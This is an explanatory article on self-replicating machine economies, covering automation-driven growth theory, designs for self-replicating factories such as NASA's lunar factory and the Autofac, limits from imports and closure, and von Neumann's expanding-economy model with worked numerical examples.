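# Self-replicating machine economies: how fast machines could build more machines

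## What it means for machines to build machines

A self-replicating machine economy is one in which mines, power plants, factories, robots and computers together produce everything needed to make more of themselves, with little or no human labour. No such economy exists. The idea belongs to both engineering and the theory of economic growth. In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested its entire surplus in production. Advances in AI have made the idea more relevant in practice. If robots and AI could do every production task that people now do (full automation), a shortage of workers would no longer hold back new factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that physical production would then double roughly once a year.

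A self-replicating machine economy nearly always copies a whole network of mines, plants and factories, although the term suggests a single robot assembling its twin. The network has replicated when there are two of everything in it. No machine in the network can copy itself, or needs to. Binder notes that a humanoid robot has much the same parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. Making the motors requires copper, which requires a mine and a smelter, and running the smelter requires a power plant. The electronics come from a chip factory full of equipment made in other factories.

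On Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. An economy of such robots would take far longer to double, because a second robot is of little use without a second set of machine tools to run, a second building to house them and more electricity to power them. Robots and computer chips are only a small part of what the whole network has to make.

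### Capital, growth rates and doubling times

Economists call the equipment and buildings that a producer uses year after year its capital. Capital wears out and ages, and the yearly loss is called depreciation. An economy can consume its output or invest it in new capital, and the saving rate is the share it invests. Some of that investment only replaces depreciated capital. If an economy has 300 machines and one in twenty wears out each year, it has to build 15 machines a year to keep 300, and the stock grows only if it builds more than that.

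The growth rate, *g*, is the continuous rate at which capital or output grows, so a stock multiplies by *e*^(*gt*) over *t* years. The stock doubles when *e*^(*gt*) equals 2, so its doubling time is 0.693/*g* years. An economy growing at 0.03 per year, or 3%, doubles in 23 years. At 0.10 it doubles in about seven years, and at 0.693 in one year. A stock that doubles in a year grows by 100% over that year, but its continuous rate is only 69.3% because machines finished in February are already helping to build others in March.

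### Why accumulation normally slows

A workshop's output rises sharply when each worker gets a lathe, but much less when each gets a second one, because one person can seldom run two at once. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it applies to whole countries as long as people have to run the machines.

Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025) review the economic theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. On present evidence, they write, machines and workers are complements, so the scarcer of the two limits output. As an economy grows richer, it can produce more capital but not more labour. Rich countries have therefore kept growing, at about 2% a year, by developing technology that makes each worker more productive. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, explain why capital and labour differ. An investor can keep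 buying machines, but a skill always resides in one person, who can acquire only so much of it. In their model the economy can produce everything except raw human labour.

Suppose an economy has 300 units of capital and makes 100 units of output a year, after subtracting the materials and energy used in production. Its capital-output ratio, the amount of capital needed for one unit of yearly output, is 3. If it invests 30% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to depreciation each year, then in the first year it builds 30 units of capital and loses 15. Its capital grows by 15 units, or 5%.

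If the workforce is fixed and output follows a standard textbook rule, 100 × (*K*/300)^(1/3), where *K* is capital, then doubling capital raises output by only 26%. With 600 units of capital, the economy makes 126 units a year and invests 38 of them, but depreciation takes 30, so capital grows by only 1.3% a year. Growth stops at 849 units of capital and 141 of output, where all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital.

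Saving more does not help much. If the same economy invested 80% of its output instead of 30%, the ceiling would rise from 141 units to 231, but people would eventually consume only 46 units a year instead of 99. Binder similarly explains that people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce because there would be nobody to staff more factories.

### When machines replace the workers

Let robots and computers take over every job, and count them as capital along with the plants they work in. Twice the capital now means twice the machine tools and also twice the hands, so output doubles too. Output has become proportional to capital, and the growth rate follows from simple bookkeeping:

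*g* = *s*/*v* − *d*

Here *s* is the saving rate, *v* the capital-output ratio and *d* the depreciation rate. Trammell and Korinek use the same equation with *A* in place of 1/*v*, and they read *A* as the number of machines a machine can build per year. These terms stay the same as capital accumulates, so in the example *g* is 0.30/3 − 0.05 = 0.05 every year.

| Year | Output with a fixed workforce | Output when machines replace workers |
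|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 113 | 165 |
| 20 | 122 | 272 |
| 50 | 135 | 1,218 |

The two economies start with the same capital, the same saving rate and the same technology. (The comparison slightly flatters the automated one, which has to pay for its robots. If they add a tenth to the capital it needs, growth falls from 5% to 4.1%.)

Growth of 5% a year is fast but not explosive, since output doubles only every 14 years. Under full automation, however, saving more raises the growth rate. Investing 80% of output in the automated economy raises it to about 22% and cuts the doubling time to 3.2 years. With a fixed workforce, investing that much would only raise the level at which output stops growing. To double in a single year, an economy with 5% depreciation that reinvests everything needs a capital-output ratio of about 1.35, less than half the figure in the example. Running the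 same plants for more hours a week would lower the ratio, but only data on real industries can show whether they could reach 1.35.

To replicate, a robot that can take over every job must also last long enough to help make its own replacement. Ray and Mookherjee therefore impose a "self-replication condition", which requires that making robots with robots be both possible and economical once ordinary machinery is cheap enough. When this condition holds, the price of a robot depends on the price of machinery and no longer on wages. Given enough patient savers, the economy can then keep growing by accumulating capital, without any technical progress.

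In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson made an early calculation of this kind in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Machines that could replace workers raised world economic growth from 4.3% a year, a doubling every 16 years, to 45%, a doubling every 18 months. Some of the gain came from his assumption that computer prices would keep halving every two years.

### Automating production and automating research

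People often expect AI to speed up growth through research, by making discoveries that raise productivity. Trammell and Korinek consider the automation of production separately and reach a firmer conclusion about it. If machines can substitute closely enough for workers in making goods, including more machines, growth rises dramatically even if research continues at its old pace. The share of income that goes to wages falls towards zero, but wages themselves may rise or fall, since a shrinking share of a fast-growing total can still be a growing amount. If technology also improves the machines, so that *A* rises, growth accelerates. In their illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

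The effect of automating research while production still needs people is less certain. More researchers make more discoveries, though with some duplication, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. The effect depends largely on the relative strength of these two tendencies. Trammell and Korinek use an earlier estimate that, for the economy as a whole, the first is about a third as strong as the second. At that ratio, automated research would bring a burst of progress but could not sustain exponential growth with a constant population. With a growing population, the long-run growth rate of technology would rise from a third to half of the population growth rate. The estimates for computer chips and software are much more favourable, and explosive growth driven by research alone remains possible. It might still fail to occur if research needs experiments that must be done in sequence,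 or data that only a larger economy can supply.

Trammell and Korinek's result for production is also limited by land and ore deposits, which nobody can manufacture. If natural resources earn a fixed 5% of income and technology stands still, growth from accumulation alone must eventually slow toward zero, as it did with a fixed workforce, only much later. Technical progress can sustain growth. In their model, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to factors that cannot accumulate. When labour is the fixed factor and earns two-thirds of income, technical progress of 1% a year supports growth of 1.5%. When only resources are fixed, at 5% of income, the same progress supports growth of 20%. Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future.

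Trammell and Korinek do not estimate the probability of full automation. They report that the usual signs of its approach were missing in 2025: workers and machines remained complements, growth was not rising, and there was little evidence in the supply chains for robots and computers that an explosion was under way.

### Physical output and GDP

So far "output" has meant a quantity of things. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy, instead adds up the market value of goods and services for final use. Statisticians remove the effect of price changes to obtain real GDP. *Chain-type indexes*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), defines a method for the American national accounts that takes its weights from two adjacent years. In effect, growth in a product counts in proportion to what buyers spend on it, and the weights change as spending changes.

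This can make the two measures diverge. Imagine an economy that produces 50 units of manufactured goods and 50 hours of childcare, each priced at one dollar. Automated factories then double the supply of goods every year, while the hours of childcare stay the same. Suppose buyers have little use for so many goods, so the price of a unit falls by three-quarters each year. Under the type of formula used in official statistics, real GDP grows by 34% in the first year, 22% in the second and 13% in the third. Measured in current dollars, GDP falls from 100 to 56 over the three years. The faster the price of goods falls, the less their growth counts towards real GDP, and the closer the economy's measured growth rate gets to that of childcare. Aghion and Jones, in a 2017 paper on AI and growth, draw the same lesson from Baumol's cost disease: growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard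 to improve.

How wide the gap becomes depends on demand. If the price of goods halves each year and buyers keep spending half their money on them, real GDP grows by 41% a year. An economy that reinvests most of its output would probably look more like this case, because new machines count in GDP as investment and the machine economy itself buys them. The gap could still be wide if consumer goods and services needed people to produce them. In one case in Trammell and Korinek, consumption grows at only a fraction of the rate at which machines multiply. If that fraction were a third, consumption would grow at 20% a year while the machine stock grew at 60%.

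AI services already show the divergence, though in computation rather than manufactured goods. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that physical computing output in the American AI sector grew by about 213% a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling every seven months. They estimate that the sector's contribution to GDP in dollars, by their own definition of the sector, grew by about 145% a year, doubling every nine months. Adjusted for falling prices at a given level of quality, that contribution grew by some 2,600% a year, doubling every two and a half months. Overall American GDP grew moderately over the same period. The 2,600% figure is the least reliable because it treats AI benchmark scores as a measure of economic value. Korinek and McKelvey add that the gap may narrow if AI starts to replace workers on a large scale, because buyers would then compare its price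 with workers' wages instead of with the price of last year's AI.

Binder forecasts physical output rather than GDP because, he argues, an industrial explosion would overturn the prices needed to convert one into the other. He adds that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, regardless of its price. But tonnes of steel and numbers of robots can't be combined into a single total without prices to weight them. This problem disappears in balanced growth, where every industry expands at the same rate. Steel, robots and electricity all double in the same time, so total output does too, whatever prices are used. An economy still shifting from consumer goods to machinery would have no single doubling time, since its robots might double within months while its power supply took years.

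## Designs for self-replicating factories

The growth equations assume that machines can build more machines of their own kind, which people have often called impossible. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) list the usual objections in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study. One is that machines can make only things simpler than themselves, as when an assembly line builds cars that could never build an assembly line, however many there were. Another is that a machine would need a complete description of itself to make a copy. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved the second problem in the late 1940s, about a decade after his growth model.

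### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes von Neumann's design for a self-replicating machine, which has four parts. A constructor reads a tape and builds whatever machine the tape describes. A copier duplicates any tape without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor and copier in the right order. The tape describes the other three parts but not itself.

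To reproduce the automaton, the controller first feeds the tape to the constructor, which builds a second constructor, copier and controller. The controller then feeds the same tape to the copier, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches that machine on. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, credits this double use of the tape with stopping the endless regress. The copier can duplicate the tape without a description of it, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and duplicating it when they divide. The tape can also describe extra equipment, so the automaton can make things other than itself.

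Von Neumann described only informally a physical machine that moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the instructions on its tape, and either joins it to the growing copy or throws it back. His formal proof covers an abstract version, a grid of squares that can each take one of 29 states. A single automaton with its tape would fill about 200,000 squares. The proof shows that self-reproduction is logically possible but omits fuel, wear and repair.

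Assuming a sea of ready-made parts also leaves out most of the engineering. A robot that only had to insert a fuse to complete a copy of itself would replicate easily, but only because someone else had built nearly all of the copy. Von Neumann knew that a poor choice of parts could make the problem trivial. A factory that starts from soil or ore must also make the parts.

### Closure

Closure is the share of a system's parts, materials and energy that it can produce itself. Freitas and Merkle distinguish three kinds. With matter closure, a system can turn the raw materials around it into every part it contains. With energy closure, it can generate enough power, in the right forms, to do so. With information closure, it can direct all the work without outside operators. A system with all three still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects them itself.

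A factory must also make enough of each part fast enough. If a replica needs 1,000 bearings and the factory makes 500 a year, replication takes at least two years, however quickly the factory makes everything else.

Designers fill a gap by adding a machine, but that machine's own parts may need further machines. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the NASA study, show that this process ends only if *m*, the average number of new parts that the design must add to make each existing part, is below 1. A list that begins with 1,000 parts then stops growing at 1,000/(1 − *m*), which is 5,000 parts when *m* is 0.8 and 20,000 when it is 0.95.

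The list is finite, because existing factories together make the equipment for new factories, although people run them. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient group of factories could be. Freitas and Merkle mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and limestone and made nearly every part of its cars. The complex came close to full closure for cars, but full closure for the furnaces, presses and machine tools that made them is much harder.

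### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 summer study produced a design for a whole factory that could replicate itself on the Moon. A 100-tonne "seed" lands, and its robots spend a year setting it up. Paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which uses hydrofluoric acid to extract the useful elements. Other machines cast metal and basalt parts, finish them with lasers and make electronics. Assembly robots put everything together under a roof of solar cells. The seed factory measures 120 metres across, needs 1.7 megawatts of power and makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year. It can use them to grow, to build a second factory or, after some rearrangement, to make other products.

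According to Freitas and Merkle, the team aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy. It did not aim for full information closure, because operators on Earth could control the machines remotely. On paper, the team reached full materials closure by avoiding the need for many exotic elements and including a 7-tonne chip plant.

To check materials closure, Freitas and Zachary calculate an extraction ratio for each element:

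*R* = *O*/(*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the factory's mass, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. *R* is the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of factory. Suppose an element makes up 1% of the factory but only 0.1% of the soil, and the plant recovers 90% of it. *R* is then about 11, so a 100-tonne replica requires about 1,100 tonnes of soil. If the plant extracts all the elements from the same soil, the element with the highest *R* determines how much the robots must dig. Removing one rare metal from the design can therefore reduce the total amount of digging.

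The one-year replication time has much weaker support, because the team assumed it and then sized the equipment to match. The team chose a mass of 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much, and partly because some equipment could not be made much smaller. For example, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne, and the seed needs two slightly larger ones. Freitas and Zachary's estimates of the power requirement range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, and they call their component figures crude.

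The doubling time depends on how the factories divide the work as well as on the replication time. Suppose each factory builds its replica alone, and the replica contributes nothing until it is complete. Ten years after landing, including the year of setup, 512 factories would be making about 51,000 tonnes a year. If all the existing factories instead cooperate on each new one, it starts work sooner, and Freitas and Zachary calculate that output would reach about a million tonnes a year in the same ten years. This is close to continuous growth at *g* = 1 per year, or a doubling time of 8.3 months.

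### Desert machines and gradual bootstrapping

In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a design for a self-replicating factory in Earth's deserts. *Robot, Build Thyself*, by the journalist Thomas Bass, describes suitcase-sized robots that run on ceramic tracks among solar panels. Lackner and Wendt named them auxons. Some dig up dirt, some carry it to electric ovens, and others shape the metals and silicon from the ovens into parts and assemble them. The colony has no central computer, and each machine reacts only to what happens near it. Lackner and Wendt estimated that developing the system would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion.

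The colony begins at the size of a football field and doubles every three to six months. Freitas and Merkle give figures of about 20 kg per auxon and one auxon per ten square metres, so the first field would hold about 500 robots weighing 10 tonnes in total, plus the panels, tracks and ovens.

Bass writes that a colony doubling every six months could cover North America in ten years, but his arithmetic is wrong. Ten years allows only twenty doublings, which would expand a colony the size of a football field to about 5,600 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Delaware. Covering the continent would take 32 doublings, or 16 years at that pace and eight years if the colony doubled every three months.

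The chemistry is the best-developed part of the proposal. Aluminium smelters use a fluorine compound to lower the melting point of the ore, but fluorine is scarce in ordinary dirt. Lackner and Wendt instead use silicon and carbon to strip oxygen from the metals at up to 2,300°C, and their process regenerates both. Freitas and Merkle object that the proposal does not give the composition of the auxons, or of the crucibles, sensors and chip plant they would need. Lackner and Wendt therefore showed closure only for the chemicals used in refining.

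A 2013 plan for lunar industry starts without closure. Its first machines are remote-controlled and can make only some of their own equipment. Later generations make more of it, until the industry can run and expand without supplies from Earth. Landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years would leave 156 tonnes of equipment, 13 times the mass landed, including 60 humanoid robots. Launching 41 tonnes instead, to speed up manufacturing, could leave as much as 40,000 tonnes, nearly 1,000 times the mass launched, and 100,000 robots. The plan has no fixed replication time, because each generation differs from the last. The design in *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) also starts small, with a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it begins to replicate.

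### Imports and the last few per cent

A system that can make 95% of its own mass must import 5 tonnes for every 100 tonnes it builds. If its mass doubles every year, its imports must double every year too.

| Year | Tonnes built that year | Imports at 95% closure | Imports at 99% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 2,560 | 512 |
| 20 | 52 million | 2.6 million | 520,000 |

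If outside suppliers can send no more than 1,000 tonnes a year, a system that doubles every year with 95% closure reaches that limit in its ninth year. After that it can add at most 20,000 tonnes a year, and within a decade its growth falls below 10% a year. Raising closure to 99% cuts imports to a fifth, but this delays the limit by only 2.3 years. To keep doubling every year, the system needs either full closure or suppliers that grow as fast as it does.

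Studies of manufacturing in space put achievable closure at 90–96%. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that the body needs in small amounts but cannot make. These are typically microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but require heavy, specialised equipment to produce. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips it makes at a time. Importing the chips therefore saves tonnes of equipment for every few ounces of cargo.

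The last few per cent are hardest because designers leave out the parts that need the most equipment per kilogram. Freitas and Merkle report that the lead engineer of a later, volunteer-run lunar project planned to reach 99% by weight first and then begin a "battle" over the rest.

One way to close the gap is to use simpler electronics. The engineer Alex Ellery has proposed a replicator built around the electric motor and the vacuum tube, with 3D printers making every part. Tubes are much easier to make than chips, but they are bulky and use a lot of power. A factory that depended on modern AI would still have to import its chips or do its computing elsewhere.

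Nobody has built a machine that replicates itself from raw materials. In the 1950s Lionel Penrose and Homer Jacobson built simple devices that formed copies of themselves out of ready-made units. Later, Jackrit Suthakorn and colleagues built LEGO robots that could assemble replicas. According to Freitas and Merkle, the first of these robots were remote-controlled and needed fixtures in their surroundings to help with assembly.

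RepRap, an open-source project, has developed 3D printers that print many of their own plastic parts, but users have to buy the motors and chips. A reader commented under Carl Feynman's post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) that a 3D printer can't also serve as a chip factory. Industrial robots have also long helped make other robots. In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where they would do this with only about 100 human supervisors. Such a plant makes more robots, but it doesn't reproduce its own building, power supply or parts suppliers.

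### The case for smaller machines

Feynman, an engineer, argues that a miniature factory could replicate much faster than a full-sized one. His proposed "Autofac" is a 50 kg metal shed, one metre on each side. It contains a small two-armed robot, a milling machine, a lathe and other metalworking tools, all about a fifth of normal size. AI in a distant data centre controls it.

Feynman estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build the machines in an ordinary machine shop. At one-fifth scale, he reckons, the work takes a fifth of the time. The robot works around the clock, which makes it four times as fast, but he doubles the time because it is clumsier than a person:

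1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

The factor of 1/5 comes from geometry. A cutting tool moving at the same speed in metres per second crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time. The small part has 1/125 of the mass, so the small machine processes less metal per hour than the large one. But the small machine also weighs 1/125 as much, so it processes its own weight in one-fifth of the time.

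With a doubling time of five weeks, one Autofac becomes about 1,000 in a year, with a total mass of 50 tonnes. A full-sized robotic machine shop doubling every 25 weeks would become four shops, weighing 25 tonnes in total. After two years, the Autofacs would total 50,000 tonnes and the machine shops 100 tonnes. Feynman would keep the machines small for most of the expansion and build larger ones only at the end.

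Feynman's own exceptions weaken his argument. Small machines need proportionally larger electric motors. Small ovens lose heat too quickly, and steelmaking has the same problem on a larger scale. He guesses that the smallest sensible batch of molten steel is a cubic metre, enough for 100 Autofacs. One mill pouring five batches a day could supply 15,000 Autofacs.

The five-week estimate also excludes most of the supply chain. An Autofac is 92% steel, but it receives that steel as castings, rods and plates, along with electricity and finished electronics. The estimate therefore applies to a machine shop with suppliers, and is of little use for an economy that has to make its own steel.

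Other steps would not speed up. Many chemical reactions take as long in a small vessel as in a large one, and cutting a solar panel into smaller pieces does not increase its power per kilogram. Making the same products five times as fast requires five times the power. The Autofac draws 3 kilowatts, or 60 watts per kilogram, compared with 17 for NASA's lunar factory, which also refines its own materials. Feynman suggests sharing one giant windmill, arguing that a windmill's output rises with the fifth power of its height. A reader corrected the exponent to about 2.4. If a windmill keeps the same shape, its mass rises with roughly the cube of its height, so a larger one would produce less power per kilogram.

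A few steps that don't speed up can cancel much of the gain. If a fifth of the work of replication takes as long as before and the rest goes five times faster, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 of the original, so the factory replicates 2.8 times faster. If half the work stays at its old speed, the factory replicates only 1.7 times faster.

Living things give some support to the idea that smaller replicators are faster. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some built and some only proposed. They fitted the line *t* = 1.78 × 10⁷ × *M*^(1/4), with time in seconds and mass in kilograms. On this line, a machine with 1/125 of the mass replicates 3.3 times faster, somewhat less than Feynman's factor of five. The designs themselves scatter widely around it:

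| Design | Mass | Proposed replication time | Time on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxon | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 1.2 years |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 5 weeks | 1.5 years |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's self-replicating space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |

The auxon, the lunar factory and the probe look close to the line, as Freitas and Merkle describe them, only because the chart covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass. The line is weak evidence about machines because it is based mostly on organisms and the machines' replication times are largely assumptions. Replication time also depends on how much processing the inputs still need. The LEGO robots replicated unusually fast for their size because they started from finished parts.

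Imports would limit the Autofac as well. Feynman calls the non-steel parts a "starter pack" and says it weighs about a kilogram, which matches the 2% of the machine that is neither steel nor lubricant. The lubricant and cutting fluid would add another 3 kg. He imagines a billion Autofacs after three years on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, which would require a billion starter packs. An outside electronics industry would have to grow about a thousandfold a year to supply them.

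Feynman expects an Autofac to import human help too, by asking a person for advice when it meets a problem it can't solve. If requests per machine stayed constant, the number of advisers would have to grow as fast as the number of machines. He hopes that sharing each solution with every Autofac will make requests rare enough, but admits that he can't prove it.

A machining engineer who replied to Feynman said that automated workshops needed a lot of routine help. The engineer's former employer had tried for more than a decade to fully automate production, and its robotic cells often ran unattended for six hours or more. But workers still replaced worn cutting tools once or twice a shift, then spent 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts' dimensions right again. At times they had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. Feynman answered that a mobile pair of robot arms could do these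 chores. The engineer estimated that a system able to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers, and said full closure would also require circuit boards, chips, plastics, lubricants and furnace linings.

Another reader questioned the small size. Container ships can deliver far more than 50 kg to Baffin Island, so a designer could start with a network a thousand times larger, with better alloys, harder cutting tools and its own lubricant plant. Feynman replied that he had chosen the small size for speed, since a thousandfold gain each year would soon outweigh any inefficiency. The larger network would be harder to design and slower at cutting metal, but it could make more of the parts the Autofac has to import.

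## Von Neumann's model of an expanding economy

Von Neumann's growth model takes a list of what every production process uses and makes, and yields the fastest rate at which the whole economy can grow. Unlike NASA's lunar design, it does not assume a replication time. Von Neumann presented the model at Princeton in 1932 and published it in German in 1937, but few economists studied it before the English translation, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, appeared in 1945.

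### Goods and processes

The economy has *n* goods and *m* processes. Each process uses certain amounts of goods at the start of a period and produces certain amounts at the end. Process *i* uses *a*ᵢⱼ units of good *j* and makes *b*ᵢⱼ units of it. The *a*'s form the input matrix, a table with one row for each process and one column for each good. The *b*'s form the output matrix, which has the same layout. Several processes may make the same good, and one process may make several goods at once. Part of the problem is to find which processes are worth running.

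Von Neumann assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling a process doubles its inputs and outputs. He also assumes that people reinvest all income beyond what workers need for the "necessities of life".

Labour has no row or column of its own. If workers eat 10 kg of bread while smelting a tonne of copper, the bread counts as an input to the copper, just like the ore. This works only if more workers are always available at the same wage, so von Neumann assumes that labour and natural resources can expand without limit. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, find the same view of labour among the classical economists, who thought the workforce grew as fast as employers' demand for it.

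### The conditions on quantities and prices

Von Neumann looks for balanced growth, in which the scale of every process, *x*ᵢ, multiplies by the same growth factor α each period. A factor of 1.05 means growth of 5% per period. For every good *j*, the quantities must satisfy

α × Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ ≤ Σᵢ *b*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ

The right side is what the economy makes in this period, and the left side is what it needs for the next, larger round of production. If the economy makes more of a good than it needs, that good's price is zero.

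The prices, *y*ⱼ, must satisfy a matching condition for every process *i*:

β × Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ ≥ Σⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ

Here β is the interest factor, which is 1.05 when the interest rate is 5% per period. The left side is the cost of the inputs plus interest, and the right side is what the products sell for. No process can earn more than its inputs plus interest for long, because investors would move into it and drive up the cost of its inputs. Nobody runs a process that earns less.

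Von Neumann proved that quantities and prices satisfying all these conditions always exist, and that α then equals β. This common value is the largest factor by which the economy can keep expanding in fixed proportions. It is also the smallest interest factor at which some set of prices leaves no process with a profit after interest. The corresponding growth rate is called the von Neumann growth rate, and the proportions that achieve it are called the fastest-growing mix, or von Neumann ray. If the factor is below 1, the economy cannot replace what it uses and must shrink.

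### A two-good example

Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy, and production uses up all its inputs each period.

| To make | Machines needed | Energy needed |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One unit of energy | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Producing one machine and one unit of energy requires a total of 0.5 machines and 0.5 units of energy. If the economy makes the two goods in equal numbers, its output is therefore twice its input, a growth factor of 2 per period. A stock of 100 machines and 100 units of energy grows to 200 of each after one period and 400 after two. This one-to-one mix grows fastest. If a period lasts a year, the continuous growth rate is 0.693 per year.

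The matching prices are $4 for a machine and $3 for a unit of energy. The inputs for a machine cost 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = $2, and those for a unit of energy cost 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = $1.50. Both goods sell for twice what they cost to make, so the interest factor is also 2.

Now suppose the economy starts with 150 machines and 50 units of energy. At these prices this stock is worth slightly more than the balanced one, $750 against $700. But 50 units of energy are enough to make only 100 of each good, using 50 of the machines. The other 100 machines stand idle and, in this simple version, are worthless by the next period. From then on the economy can double every period, but it will always be half the size it would have been with a balanced start.

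The economy could use all its machines to make only energy. Its whole stock is exactly enough to make 500 units, worth $1,500, so the value of the stock doubles on schedule. But production then stops permanently because no machines are left.

Most of the loss disappears if idle machines can be stored. The economy can then use 67 machines and all the energy to make 83 machines and 167 units of energy. Adding the 83 machines it left idle gives it 167 of each good, compared with 200 after a balanced start. Real economies can store many goods. Finding the fastest way to correct a bad starting mix is a separate problem.

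### Why growth and interest meet

At prices of $4 and $3, no process more than doubles the value of its inputs, so no production plan can more than double the value of the economy's whole stock in a period. Balanced growth multiplies that value by the growth factor, so the factor cannot exceed 2. The one-to-one mix reaches this limit.

Zalai (2004), in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, gives the general argument in one line:

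α × (value of inputs) ≤ (value of outputs) ≤ β × (value of inputs)

The left half comes from the conditions on quantities and the right half from the conditions on prices. Overproduced goods have a price of zero and loss-making processes are not used, so neither adds to the totals and both halves become equalities. As long as the output has some value, α and β must be equal.

Other mixes and prices in the two-good economy show the two factors approaching each other from opposite sides:

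| Choice (machines : energy) | Machines | Energy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output mix 2 : 1 | 2.86 | 1.11 | Growth factor 1.11 |
| Output mix 1 : 2 | 1.25 | 3.33 | Growth factor 1.25 |
| Output mix 1 : 1 | 2 | 2 | Growth factor 2 |
| Price ratio 1 : 1 | 1.67 | 2.5 | Interest factor 2.5 |
| Price ratio 2 : 1 | 2.5 | 1.43 | Interest factor 2.5 |
| Price ratio 4 : 3 | 2 | 2 | Interest factor 2 |

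For a mix, the middle columns give each good's output divided by the amount used in production. The lower figure limits the economy's growth, so the best mix makes it as high as possible. For a price ratio, these columns give each good's sales value divided by its production cost. The higher figure sets the interest factor, and the right prices make it as low as possible.

Proving that the two always meet is harder when there are thousands of goods and processes. Von Neumann studied the ratio of the value of outputs to the value of inputs. This can be pictured as a game in which one player chooses the mix to make the ratio large and the other chooses prices to make it small. In 1928 he had proved the minimax theorem, that any two-player game of pure conflict with a finite number of moves has a value that each player can secure whatever the other does. That theorem covers only the case in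 which the inputs always have a value of 1, so he needed a more general proof.

Von Neumann based his proof on a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Under this theorem, any continuous rule that sends each point of a disc to a point of the same disc leaves at least one point where it is. The same holds for similar shapes in any number of dimensions, including the set of all possible mixes. Von Neumann paired each mix with the prices that make the ratio smallest, and each set of prices with the mixes that make it largest. These best replies can jump suddenly, but Brouwer's theorem requires continuity, so he smoothed them by averaging over nearby points. The rule that takes a mix to its prices and back to a mix is then continuous, so it returns at least one mix to itself. As the smoothing shrinks to zero, such mixes lead to a solution in which the mix and prices are exact best replies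 to each other.

Computing the growth factor does not require this argument. In *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966) guess a growth factor, multiply the input matrix by it and subtract the result from the output matrix. They treat the resulting table as the payoffs of a two-player game. If the game's value is positive, the guess is too low, and if it is negative, the guess is too high. In the two-good economy, a guess of 1.5 gives a value of about 0.125 and a guess of 2.5 gives about −0.125. Halving the range about 14 times is enough for three accurate digits.

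### Machines that last for several periods

Real machines last longer than one production period. Von Neumann accounts for this by treating a machine at each stage of wear as a different good. A workshop that uses a new lathe produces its usual parts and a one-year-old lathe, which then becomes an input to another process. Kurz and Salvadori trace this method to the nineteenth-century economist Robert Torrens.

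A simple example, which ignores materials, is a robot that builds one robot per period and wears out after two periods. One process turns a new robot into a new robot and an old one, and another turns an old robot into a new one. If there are *N* new robots and *O* old ones, the next period begins with *N* + *O* new robots and *N* old ones. The proportions stay fixed only if the growth factor α satisfies α² = α + 1, so α is about 1.618 and the stock grows by 62% per period. The stock would double each period if robots lasted forever, and would not grow if they lasted only one period.

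The price conditions also determine depreciation. An old robot is worth 1/1.618, or 62%, of a new one, so a robot loses 38% of its value in its first period and the rest in its second. Vagliasindi (1991) points out in *Extensions of von Neumann's Theory of Economic Growth* that the model can determine when owners should scrap a machine. They scrap it when every process that uses it runs at a loss, which may happen long before it breaks.

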